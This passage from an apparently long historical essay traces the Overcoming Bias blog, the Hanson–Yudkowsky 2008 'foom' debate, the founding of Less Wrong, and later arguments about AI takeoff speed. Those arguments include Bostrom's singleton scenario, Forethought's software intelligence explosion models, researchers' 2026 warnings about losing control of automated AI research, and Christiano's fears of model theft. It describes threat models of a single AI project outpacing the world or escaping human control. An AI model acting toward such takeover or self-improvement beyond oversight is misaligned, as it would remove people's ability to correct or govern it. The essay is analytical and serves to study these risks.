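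Many readers replied that they could not keep up with daily posts and would welcome a slower pace. They were less sure about voting, and several expected it to bring the groupthink they had seen on Digg and Reddit. A reader called Abigail imagined a believer who posts that the Bible is the cure for bias and gets all his friends to vote for it. Another reader called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" and doubted that it was worth rebuilding without them.

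*Timeline of the rationality community* gives the dates of the split. Somebody registered the name lesswrong.com on 10 December 2008, while the AI debate was still going on. A test version of the site opened on 26 February 2009, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. These two opening dates probably explain why some accounts put the launch in February and others, such as the EA Forum, in early March. Editors were originally going to promote the best Less Wrong posts to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as a front page for both sites. By the end of February Yudkowsky, Hanson and "Nick", presumably Bostrom, had changed some of their plans, and the two sites soon became separate.

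### Less Wrong's ban on AI

Less Wrong banned AI as a subject at first, at Yudkowsky's request. In *And say no more of it*, posted in February 2009, he announced that Friendly AI, the singularity and the intelligence explosion would be off limits for the new site's first two months. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, the ban ran to the end of April. Users joked about it, sometimes calling the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

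Yudkowsky gave several reasons. He had wanted to write about AI for years, had written too much about it in the previous months, and apologised to readers who weren't interested. He wanted Less Wrong to have a broad audience. He also thought the idea of Friendly AI made people less enthusiastic about ordinary work. For example, handing out leaflets to promote clear thinking seems worthwhile, but it starts to seem trivial if the reason for doing it is that it might attract donors, who might pay for theorists, who might one day work out how to build a safe AI.

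Yudkowsky said openly that he hoped to "produce rationalists" first and then recruit some of them to his cause. LessWrong was therefore partly a way of finding people to work on AI, even though the site banned talk of the subject. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives a similar account. People on his old mailing list had frustrated him by failing to reason in ways he thought obvious, and his own research on AI safety had gone more slowly than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the skills he thought such research needed.

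One reader objected that nobody can fully serve one purpose while also making moves towards another. Yudkowsky answered that this might not hold for people, who are not perfect reasoners. As a safeguard, he told users to vote down anyone who kept steering conversations towards a favourite cause. This would stop the most obvious recruiting, but a later commenter noticed that the Singularity Institute was still the only cause recruiting on the site, even though Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that others were welcome.

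### Was there a purge?

Some people thought Hanson had thrown his co-writers out. Chris Masse, who ran Midas Oracle, wrote of a "purge" and of people Hanson had "expelled". He noticed that links to Yudkowsky's old posts on Overcoming Bias now led to Less Wrong, while Justin Wolfers's four posts were still in place.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had asked to have his posts moved and that nobody else had asked. He said Yudkowsky had chosen to leave to build a community with software that let readers score one another's comments. The programmers who built Less Wrong had also written code for Hanson's new site. Hanson's account fits what Yudkowsky had been saying since November, so the charge of expulsion looks wrong.

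Masse had a better point about group blogs. He quoted Hanson's view that lead authors' personalities define a blog more than its topic does, and offered Freakonomics as a counterexample because it kept to economics and still had many active writers. Overcoming Bias had also recruited many authors, but it depended so heavily on two of them that it could not easily survive losing one.

Hanson ran Overcoming Bias as a personal blog for three years. In 2012 he brought in three co-bloggers, Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman, so that he would have more time to write a book. In the post *Welcome Carl Shulman*, he told readers he and Shulman had often disagreed but that Shulman was always thoughtful and clear. A commenter mocked the choice, pointing out that Shulman's own blog had a Google ranking of 0, compared with 5 for Grace's and Wiblin's and 7 for Overcoming Bias. The arrangement ended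 in 2013, when Hanson decided his working habits had changed enough for him to manage the blog alone.

### Where the contributors went

Several of these people went on to work on AI safety or related problems. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong, a regular contributor in 2007, as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011. But Armstrong had also studied at Oxford, so he could have come into contact with FHI without the blog.

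Shulman was working for the Singularity Institute by 2012. At a conference in Oxford that December, he spoke about whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones, according to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He had raised the same problem four years earlier, when he asked Hanson how anyone would keep emulations under control. In 2014 he and Bostrom published a paper on choosing embryos for higher intelligence.

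In about 2014, Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a small research group that collects evidence about how AI is likely to develop. Its main interests are close to Hanson's questions about how often technologies advance in sudden jumps. Wiblin became the host of a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, including on careers in AI safety.

These people were often interested in the subject before they wrote for Overcoming Bias, so the blog can't be credited with recruiting all of them. Hanson chose Grace, Wiblin and Shulman because they already had blogs and shared his interests. For them, Overcoming Bias was probably more a place to reach readers than the reason they took up the subject.

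### A grant to study many AIs

In 2016, eight years after the debate, Hanson got money for his side of the argument. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, made a grant to George Mason University for his research on AI. In its *Proposal Budget Summary*, the university requested $264,525 over three years from May 2016, including about $106,000 for a share of Hanson's salary and $93,000 for an assistant.

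Hanson had first written the proposal in May 2015 for another funder, the Future of Life Institute. He divided AI scenarios into *unipolar* ones, in which one actor or a tight coalition dominates, and *multipolar* ones, in which many independent actors matter. He proposed to assume a multipolar world and a fairly steady accumulation of software tools leading to human-level AI, and then work out what would probably happen to society.

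He planned to spend the first year collecting models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how much programmers differ in productivity. In the second year he would apply them to AI systems nearly as capable as people, especially when those systems wrote software themselves. In the third he would give talks and publish the results, perhaps as a book. The project followed the example of *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a world of emulated brains.

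He expected the transition to human-level software to be easier to study than the transition to emulations. A partial emulation is worth little, so the change to a world of emulations would probably be abrupt and hard to forecast. Software that falls short of human ability is already useful, so economists can study the transition as well as what comes after it.

The grant is a fairly direct link to the blog, because Hanson listed the book of his debate with Yudkowsky among his five most relevant publications. But the project could not settle that debate, because Hanson assumed that no single actor would dominate, which was the point they had disagreed about. It could still describe a scenario that few others were studying. Hanson wrote that nobody had intentionally funded his work on emulations, and that he knew of nobody else inclined to take up the new project.

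Within a few months, Open Philanthropy funded work by people on both sides of the 2008 debate. Besides backing Hanson, it supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. *Timeline of the rationality community* records that it gave the institute $500,000 in August 2016, despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

### Did the blog bring people into AI safety?

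The clearest statement of the blog's influence from a funder is by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and later one of the main donors to AI safety. In his essay "Dissident Messages" (2019), Tallinn writes that he met Yudkowsky at a restaurant in California in March 2009 because he had been following Yudkowsky's blog. Less Wrong had only just opened, so most of what Tallinn had read must have appeared on Overcoming Bias. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the funder for which Hanson wrote his proposal.

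Comments from the time are in some ways better evidence, because their writers didn't know how things would turn out. When Yudkowsky asked readers about the blog's future, one thanked him, Hanson and the other writers for changing "my outlook on life, logic, and the world". When he announced the ban on discussing AI, another reader begged him to bring the subject back, since it was what he had come for. A third told Yudkowsky that he needed to recruit only one billionaire, and promised to fund him generously if the commenter ever became one. These readers liked the blog, but we don't know how many of them acted on what they read.

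In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, 31 per cent had first heard of the movement through Less Wrong. By 2020 the figure had fallen to 8.2 per cent. Effective altruists later paid for much of the research on AI safety, so Less Wrong was an important route into the field, at least for a few years.

But most of that influence belongs to Less Wrong, which at its peak had over 15,000 page views a day, nearly twice as many as Overcoming Bias had when Yudkowsky wrote for it. Less Wrong also gained readers through a long Harry Potter story about a boy who thinks like a scientist, which Yudkowsky began publishing in February 2010. A quarter of the 1,636 readers in a 2013 survey had found the site through the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked nearly everyone who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come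 across the institute, and four named the story.

Memory is also a poor guide to the blog's influence on AI safety. Yudkowsky's old posts moved to Less Wrong, so someone who read his 2007 essays in 2011 would remember reading them there, even though he had written them for Overcoming Bias. Interviewers also ask people who joined the field about the blog, while people who read the same posts and went back to their jobs have had little reason to write about them.

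### What would have happened without it?

In FHI's final report, Sandberg gives the blog little credit. He calls it a "seed" for Less Wrong, describes it as a forum on rationality and the future, and credits Bostrom's post there with introducing the idea of a parliament of moral theories. But he traces FHI's main work on AI safety to a chapter on AI by Bostrom that grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg warns that his history is biased and incomplete, but he had written for the blog himself, so he had no obvious reason to play it down.

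Bostrom would very probably have written about AI even without the blog. He had been discussing its risks since before FHI existed, and was editing Yudkowsky's work before the blog began. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically on AI and gave out an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new.

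The Singularity Institute also ran its own public conference, the Singularity Summit, which was first held at Stanford in May 2006, six months before Hanson launched the blog. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through the 2010 Summit. So some of the most important connections between people worried about AI and people building it did not depend on the blog.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in February 2009 that he had spent years trying to launch a movement about the singularity directly, and it "just wasn't getting traction". The institute had existed since 2000, and he had written about the subject online since 1996. After 2006 he gained a large audience who came to read about bias. He might have started his own blog if Overcoming Bias hadn't existed, but he would have had to find readers without Hanson's contacts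 among economists or the connection with Oxford.

The blog therefore probably made a bigger difference to the community around AI safety than to the academic research. Without the blog, universities would probably still have taken up the subject at roughly the same time because of Bostrom's book. It is much less clear that thousands of programmers and students would have been ready to read the book, or to give money and change careers.

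### A small world with its own language

A community that grows out of a few websites may end up thinking alike. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one AI safety community. They say its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, because the same network attracts newcomers, teaches them its vocabulary, funds their work and judges the results. As a result, outsiders struggle to take part, and insiders can easily mistake agreement among friends for evidence.

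Overcoming Bias had some of these features early on. Its writers had known one another for years, and readers had to learn words such as "foom", "em" and "singleton". Matthew C, the reader who had called it an echo chamber on Econlib, also complained of "cultic messianic thinking" in the comments. Sandberg is proud that concepts from FHI have become almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. Ahmed and colleagues might see this as a small group spreading its jargon.

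The blog's best-known discussion of AI was a month-long public argument between its two main writers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published both sides, although Hanson was arguing against its founder. Hanson has continued to argue in public, and *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists at least eight interviews and discussions about AI between 3 and 15 May 2023. In one he talked to Grace, his former co-blogger, and in another he and Tallinn discussed whether to pause AI development.

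This is a good answer to the claim that everyone in the community agreed, but it doesn't answer the whole criticism. Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that machine intelligence would probably arrive and transform the world. People who doubted this, such as Caplan, mostly wrote elsewhere. Hanson had also warned readers about the pleasure of sharing beliefs that outsiders reject, but knowing the danger may not have protected them much.

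Ahmed and colleagues were also describing a field that was fifteen years older and had far more money. Large grants and careers advice can lead even independent thinkers to agree. The blog had much less influence of this kind because its authors were unpaid.

### The transhumanist inheritance

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more hostile criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share people and ideas and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, this inheritance motivates the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. They think such a system is inherently unsafe because engineers cannot properly test something with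 no defined purpose. They also think the promise of utopia distracts people from the harm AI does now.

Overcoming Bias's links to transhumanism are easy to confirm. The notice *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* names Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, McCluskey and Yudkowsky as transhumanist thinkers, and those five wrote 43 of the first 48 posts. FHI's first major project was about human enhancement, and Shulman and Bostrom's paper on embryos shows that the interest in selecting for intelligence lasted. Defenders of such research would say that a parent's free choice is very different from forced sterilisation by the state. Critics reply that private choices can still reward the same prejudices about whose lives are worth having.

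The description fits the wider group less well. *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of 21 contributors, which includes Wolfers and the philosopher Eric Schliesser, neither of whom was known as a transhumanist. Transhumanists also disagreed among themselves about AI, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did.

Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they say that people from this world helped start the race. Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference and found an investor through the Singularity Summit, which many people attended because they took superhuman AI seriously. Warnings about a powerful technology can also attract people to it. But none of this shows whether one AI could outpace the rest of the world. To answer that, critics would have to examine the arguments about growth, sharing and self-improvement, which a transhumanist could get right or wrong like anyone else.

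## Which later disputes about AI takeoff use the terms of 2008?

The 2008 debate ended without an estimate of how much improving one mind helps with improving the next. Yudkowsky returned to this question in 2013, and most people who have argued about takeoff since have had to take a view on it. They have paid less steady attention to Hanson's question of whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

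### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A project can put effort into larger computers, faster computers or better algorithms. All of these produce more thinking, which the project can use for another round of improvements. Whether the process fades or explodes depends on how much each round yields.

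Much of the evidence was familiar from 2008, including human evolution, chess programs and Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). But Yudkowsky now proposed that each side write down a curve for the return on investment and say which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. Someone who expects diminishing returns would have to say how steeply they diminish and check whether that curve fits the growth of our ancestors' brains.

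This brought Yudkowsky closer to Hanson, who had complained that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's concepts against data. Yudkowsky still took an inside view, though, and the paper mostly poses open questions. Other people later tried to measure the returns.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on both sides. It begins with Hanson's growth modes, but Bostrom's expectations were closer to Yudkowsky's. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

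He also gave a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People do most of the design work at first, but the system does most of it after a point that Bostrom calls the crossover.

Suppose the system does all of it, in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is proportional to I^b. Then

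dI/dt = c × I / I^b = c × I^(1−b).

This is the earlier equation for takeoff, with a = 1 − b, so successive doublings take longer if the system becomes harder to improve and less time if it becomes easier. Both sides can accept the formula and use it to state their views, but still disagree about the main questions.

The history of technology doesn't easily reveal b either. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* discusses the falling cost of computer chips, which could suggest that improvement has not been getting harder. But manufacturers were also making more and more chips, and in many industries production doubled faster than costs halved. If production doubles every 18 months and costs halve every two years, each halving takes

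2^(24/18) ≈ 2.5

times as much production as the one before. Steady progress can therefore hide rising recalcitrance.

Bostrom kept the 2008 distinction between local and distributed growth, and thought local growth more likely. He compared AI projects to the nations that built nuclear weapons and rockets, often years apart. If AI projects were similarly spaced, the first would finish a fast takeoff before the second began, and would probably become a singleton unless the projects had already joined forces.

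### Hanson still asks why one project

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in 2014 that Bostrom had hardly mentioned his main objection. He could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go from weaker than one person to stronger than everybody within weeks. He still expected machines to overtake people at nearly every mental task, though he guessed that ordinary software might need centuries to do so.

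Hanson thought "intelligence" was just a name for being good at many mental tasks on average, and that a mind does this with many specialised parts, which he called modules. A system that innovates well in many fields probably needs thousands of good modules. To innovate much better than the rest of the world, it would need much better modules, and producing those seemed to him far beyond a project on the scale of the first nuclear weapons. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and involves iron and coal, and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

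He also separated the strength of the feedback from the question of who benefits. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, this helps programmers everywhere. One project gets ahead only if the effect is much stronger inside it than outside. A project that keeps its work secret stops rivals from building on it, but also gives up income it could use to grow. So even if recalcitrance were as low as Bostrom feared, the whole economy might share in a very fast takeoff.

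That distinction is sound, but the point about modules assumes that nobody will find a method that improves thousands of them at once. One reader objected that major changes often come from new ways of using existing tools. Malcolm McLean reorganised world trade around the shipping container without inventing ships, trucks or ports. Hanson could answer that containers took years to spread and were then available to every port.

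Hanson thought emulations might bring a sudden gain, but he has otherwise kept to his position. He defended it again in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates* and shares Yudkowsky's fears.

### Christiano changes what "slow" means

By then Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for several years, had become the best-known critic of the view that takeoff would be sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as taking over "the gradualist torch" from Hanson, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding others. He was less certain than Hanson, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

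Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the economy and warfare. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

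"Slow" is a misleading word for this. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while one that doubles every 15 years grows by less than 5 per cent. Bostrom would have called such a takeoff moderate. Christiano also thought his view implied *more* change before superintelligence than the rival view did, because weaker AIs would already be having large effects.

Christiano's definition keeps the distinction between fast and slow takeoff but loses part of the distinction between local and distributed takeoff. If the economy jumped straight from Hanson's 15-year doubling time to his 13-week one, with the gains spread over thousands of firms, Hanson would call the growth distributed, but it would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Christiano connected the two questions because he thought of a fast takeoff as a small group's breakthrough, but you can't tell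 from world output how many groups produced it.

### Yudkowsky against Christiano and Ngo

Yudkowsky discussed this with Christiano, and with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, in online conversations in late 2021. He called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. The effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to be further from today.

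Yudkowsky also distrusted economic output as a measure of AI's abilities. He thought regulation held back the economy more than the limits of technology did, citing house building and vaccine production. Better AI would not remove those obstacles, so output might hardly change until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the law. If he is right, Christiano's four-year doubling might never happen, and people would get no warning from its absence. This argument also makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test, because an ordinary economy would be compatible with both safety and imminent disaster.

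Ngo said that in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had relied on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, without allowing for how messy it becomes in practice. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had since produced impressive systems without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed AI would need it to reach human-level generality. That is consistent with much of what he wrote in 2008, but it gives self-improvement a smaller role in his argument.

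Ngo then asked what new predictions Yudkowsky's deep theories made, a question close to Hanson's complaint about untested concepts. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two large examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refuses to theorise from them is using some other theory without admitting it. He did offer one checkable forecast, that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. He was wrong, since companies have begun selling rides in driverless taxis.

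Tom Davidson, a researcher who had worked on economic growth, combined the two views in a 2023 model. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that it would become clearly superhuman within another year. This takeoff has no sudden jump, as Christiano expected, but four years would give governments little time.

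### An explosion on a fixed set of computers

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025 its researchers shifted the dispute to what happens after AI takes over AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They objected to the view, close to Yudkowsky's in 2008, that everything depends on whether the first superintelligence has the right goals. They also worried about new weapons, dictators with AI, and the rights of digital minds.

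Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without new chips or data centres. Such an explosion would be faster and harder to govern than one that depends on building new factories.

The equation for Carl Shulman's argument about emulations also fits here. If R is all the research done so far, S the efficiency of the software and h a fixed amount of hardware, then

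dR/dt = h × S.

Suppose that each doubling of R produces r doublings of S. This r is the return to research that Yudkowsky had asked people to estimate. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In this simple model, each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
| --- | --- |
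| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |

The threshold is r = 1, which corresponds to a = 1 in the equation for takeoff. At r = 1.2, progress speeds up, but not dramatically. If the first doubling took two months, the software would become about a thousand times as efficient in a little over a year. That is far slower than the "weeks or hours" Yudkowsky wrote about in December 2008, but within the two years he allowed ten days later.

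Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their range for r includes values at which progress would quickly stall and values at which it would soon explode, so these figures are careful guesses more than measurements. Forethought's researchers say AI companies hold the data needed for better estimates, and want the companies to publish it.

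The model also represents research as thinking alone, but AI researchers need to run experiments, which use the same chips. James Tillman, another Forethought researcher, points out that some of the most important advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, paid off only at large scale. If a million automated researchers share a fixed set of computers, each can run only small experiments, and they may miss such ideas. Davidson is more optimistic that the explosion could get past its bottlenecks, particularly a shortage of data.

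This changes one of the arguments of 2008. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI suddenly getting thousands of times more hardware. Now people ask how far an AI could get with no more hardware, since the leading companies already own enormous amounts and rivals can't quickly buy as much.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about the software-only explosion (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He defined it as a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of computers, with roughly fixed real-world data, and delivers about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while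 Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. He expected progress to speed up greatly after that, and today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of training data, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. But both agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not very large, and that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan.

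Erdil is the sceptic in this pair, but his estimate is about as high as the one Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky in 2008. The two estimates are for different events. Erdil's explosion need not put one AI in charge of the world, but it has to happen within three years, whereas the 2008 estimate had no deadline.

In a sponsor's notice published with Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), Jane Street recalled hosting "the first FOOM Debate" in 2011 and announced a new panel for October 2026, with Kokotajlo and Erdil among the four speakers.

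### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepted that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, a loop sustains itself when k, the number of further improvements from each one, is 1. If Naam's measure works in a similar way, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only

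1 / (1 − 0.1) − 1 ≈ 11% to 1 / (1 − 0.2) − 1 = 25%

to whatever people achieve on their own. The upper figure is the same as for Yudkowsky's compiler. But k was also well below 1 in Fermi's reactor until his team had stacked enough uranium, so a low value today gives only limited comfort. Naam expects very rapid progress anyway, and admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

Naam published the article on the economist Noah Smith's blog. Smith's introduction used "FOOM" as the name of an established idea and connected it with Vernor Vinge's novels, but did not mention Hanson or Yudkowsky. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam was also sceptical that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do. Shulman's 2008 argument had relied on huge numbers of copied researchers.

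Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. These are arguments for a low r, or high recalcitrance. Hanson also expected diminishing returns, but in 2008 he had no comparable figures for AI research.

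Smith now doubts that an intelligence explosion is worth arguing about. In his introduction to Naam's article, he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion. He may be right about how capable AI will become, but the speed of its progress determines whether governments can react and competitors can catch up.

Patel takes the other side. In an essay that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because computers can check the answers and let it practise thousands of times. He adds that AIs already work at about ten times human speed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers critics of the essay, including Cindy Wu, who wrote that most of the difficulty lies in finding a measure of progress that an AI can't cheat. Patel replied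 that researchers already have such measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. The first is easy to check, but it is only an indirect sign of whether a model can do good research.

He also reported an experiment that bears on the old argument about architecture and content. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Hanson would have expected that, because he thought content mattered more. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. An AI that could do those researchers' work could therefore improve its own data, which supports Yudkowsky's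 case that it would not have to buy everything from outsiders.

### The outside view, again

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes today's dispute as one about speed and scale. Those he calls responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and could in principle match human abilities, but they doubt that it will automate its own research, become superintelligent and transform the world within a few years. He links to a 2023 essay by Hanson as one example.

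Williams argues that, before looking at detailed evidence, people should expect crazy things to happen rarely, so someone who predicts the fastest transformation in history needs very good evidence. This is an outside view, but it reaches a different conclusion from Hanson's, which made another enormous speed-up look fairly likely. Williams starts from predictions of extraordinary change, most of which fail. As in 1998 and 2008, the answer depends on which past cases you choose.

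Ngo has changed his emphasis since 2021. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) quotes him as expecting that the people now preparing for an explosion within a few years will turn out to be "directionally correct". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate, thinks the competitive culture around the San Francisco laboratories exaggerates any fear about AI. Hanson made a similar point about groups that enjoy believing what others reject, though in this case some of the believers also have access to evidence that the public lacks.

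### Automation inside the companies

On 28 September 2026 more than 20 researchers, writing in a personal capacity, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and fit years of progress into months or less. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cited Anthropic's figures on its own research and development, which show that the share done by AI with only light human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

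The scenario resembles Shulman's more than Yudkowsky's. A leading company puts AI workers into an existing research organisation, so the scenario does not need one program that rewrites itself alone. The researchers wrote that one such company could eventually run a workforce equal to millions of the best human scientists. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by the middle of 2028 AI could do research projects that take people months. The researchers fear that people could lose control of the systems, that society could not adapt in time, and that checks on power would weaken.

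People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely than Yudkowsky wanted in 2008. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a meeting in October where a group tried to list the conditions for going ahead with it and found that they meant different things by the term. Some research already counts if people may still do some of the steps. It is less clear what to call a process in which AI does everything except approve its plans and supply the hardware, which people do. He also thought the group had very different outcomes in mind, from a better version of today's AI to one whose ideas people could not understand.

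Conitzer quotes an Anthropic article, co-written by Clark, that would have pleased Hanson. It predicts that bottlenecks will still limit how fast life changes for most people, even if the laboratory runs "at the speed of compute". For example, a drug trial that follows patients for decades will still take that long. Clark evidently thinks that research inside a company could speed up enormously while the rest of life changes much more slowly. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky spent much time on that combination in 2008.

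Some people still expect foom in its original form. *Foom & Doom 1* defends the prediction of a "sharp localized takeoff" by a new and much more efficient kind of AI, which would arrive in a world that had not prepared for it. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet, and that the human brain proves such a core is possible. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar exchange about whether a baby is raw data going into the right design. On this view, the bottlenecks of today's AI companies are weak evidence about the danger, because the new AI would need far less computing.

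### Secrets and stolen models

Much of the current debate leaves out Hanson's question about who would gain. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list four conditions for recursive self-improvement to be near, all of which could be met at one company or at ten. AI must keep writing better code more quickly, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, take over more of engineers' work without a loss of quality, and do that work better than the best human programmers.

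The question has returned as a security problem. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He wanted the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. He argued that otherwise China might steal a superintelligence halfway through the intelligence explosion, and an American company that saw its models becoming dangerous could no longer risk stopping.

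Hanson had recommended spreading information to keep competitors close together. Christiano agrees that this would keep them close, but fears that two rivals with the same dangerous system would both be less able to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if the companies go ahead as fast as they can. Better security would reduce the pressure to race but would also make it easier for one company to keep its lead, an outcome that Hanson thought unlikely and Yudkowsky expected.

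Christiano's forecast also fits poorly with his 2018 definition. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output soon began doubling every year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by that definition, a possibility he had always allowed for. But output could lag years behind the technology, and then his test would not detect the takeoff until long after it had happened.

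## How do the claims of 2008 compare with AI as it has developed?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about machines that nobody has built yet, but after eighteen years we can check some of their claims about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive before copied brains and that Cyc was a dead end. Hanson was right that AI would need a lot of computing power and that competing projects would settle on similar designs. The evidence is mixed on how far one project can get ahead of the others, and nobody knows yet what happens when an AI can do all the research on its successor.

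### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind had started training earlier versions of AlphaGo on games between human experts. It gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and trained it through games against itself, and after three days the program was better than any human. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two.

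In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go well, and the program improved when its makers discarded that knowledge. "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," he wrote. He argued that if Hanson were right, DeepMind should have needed parts from many other companies, but apart from Google's own chips it had mostly needed skill in using published ideas. In about two years, and without any self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any of them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains.

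Hanson replied that simple tools had long beaten people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than anyone can, using short and general programs. He thought AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and that doing most of the world's work would take very complicated combinations of tools. He wanted to know whether one small system could outgrow everyone else across the whole economy's range of tasks, and he considered success at one game weak evidence about that.

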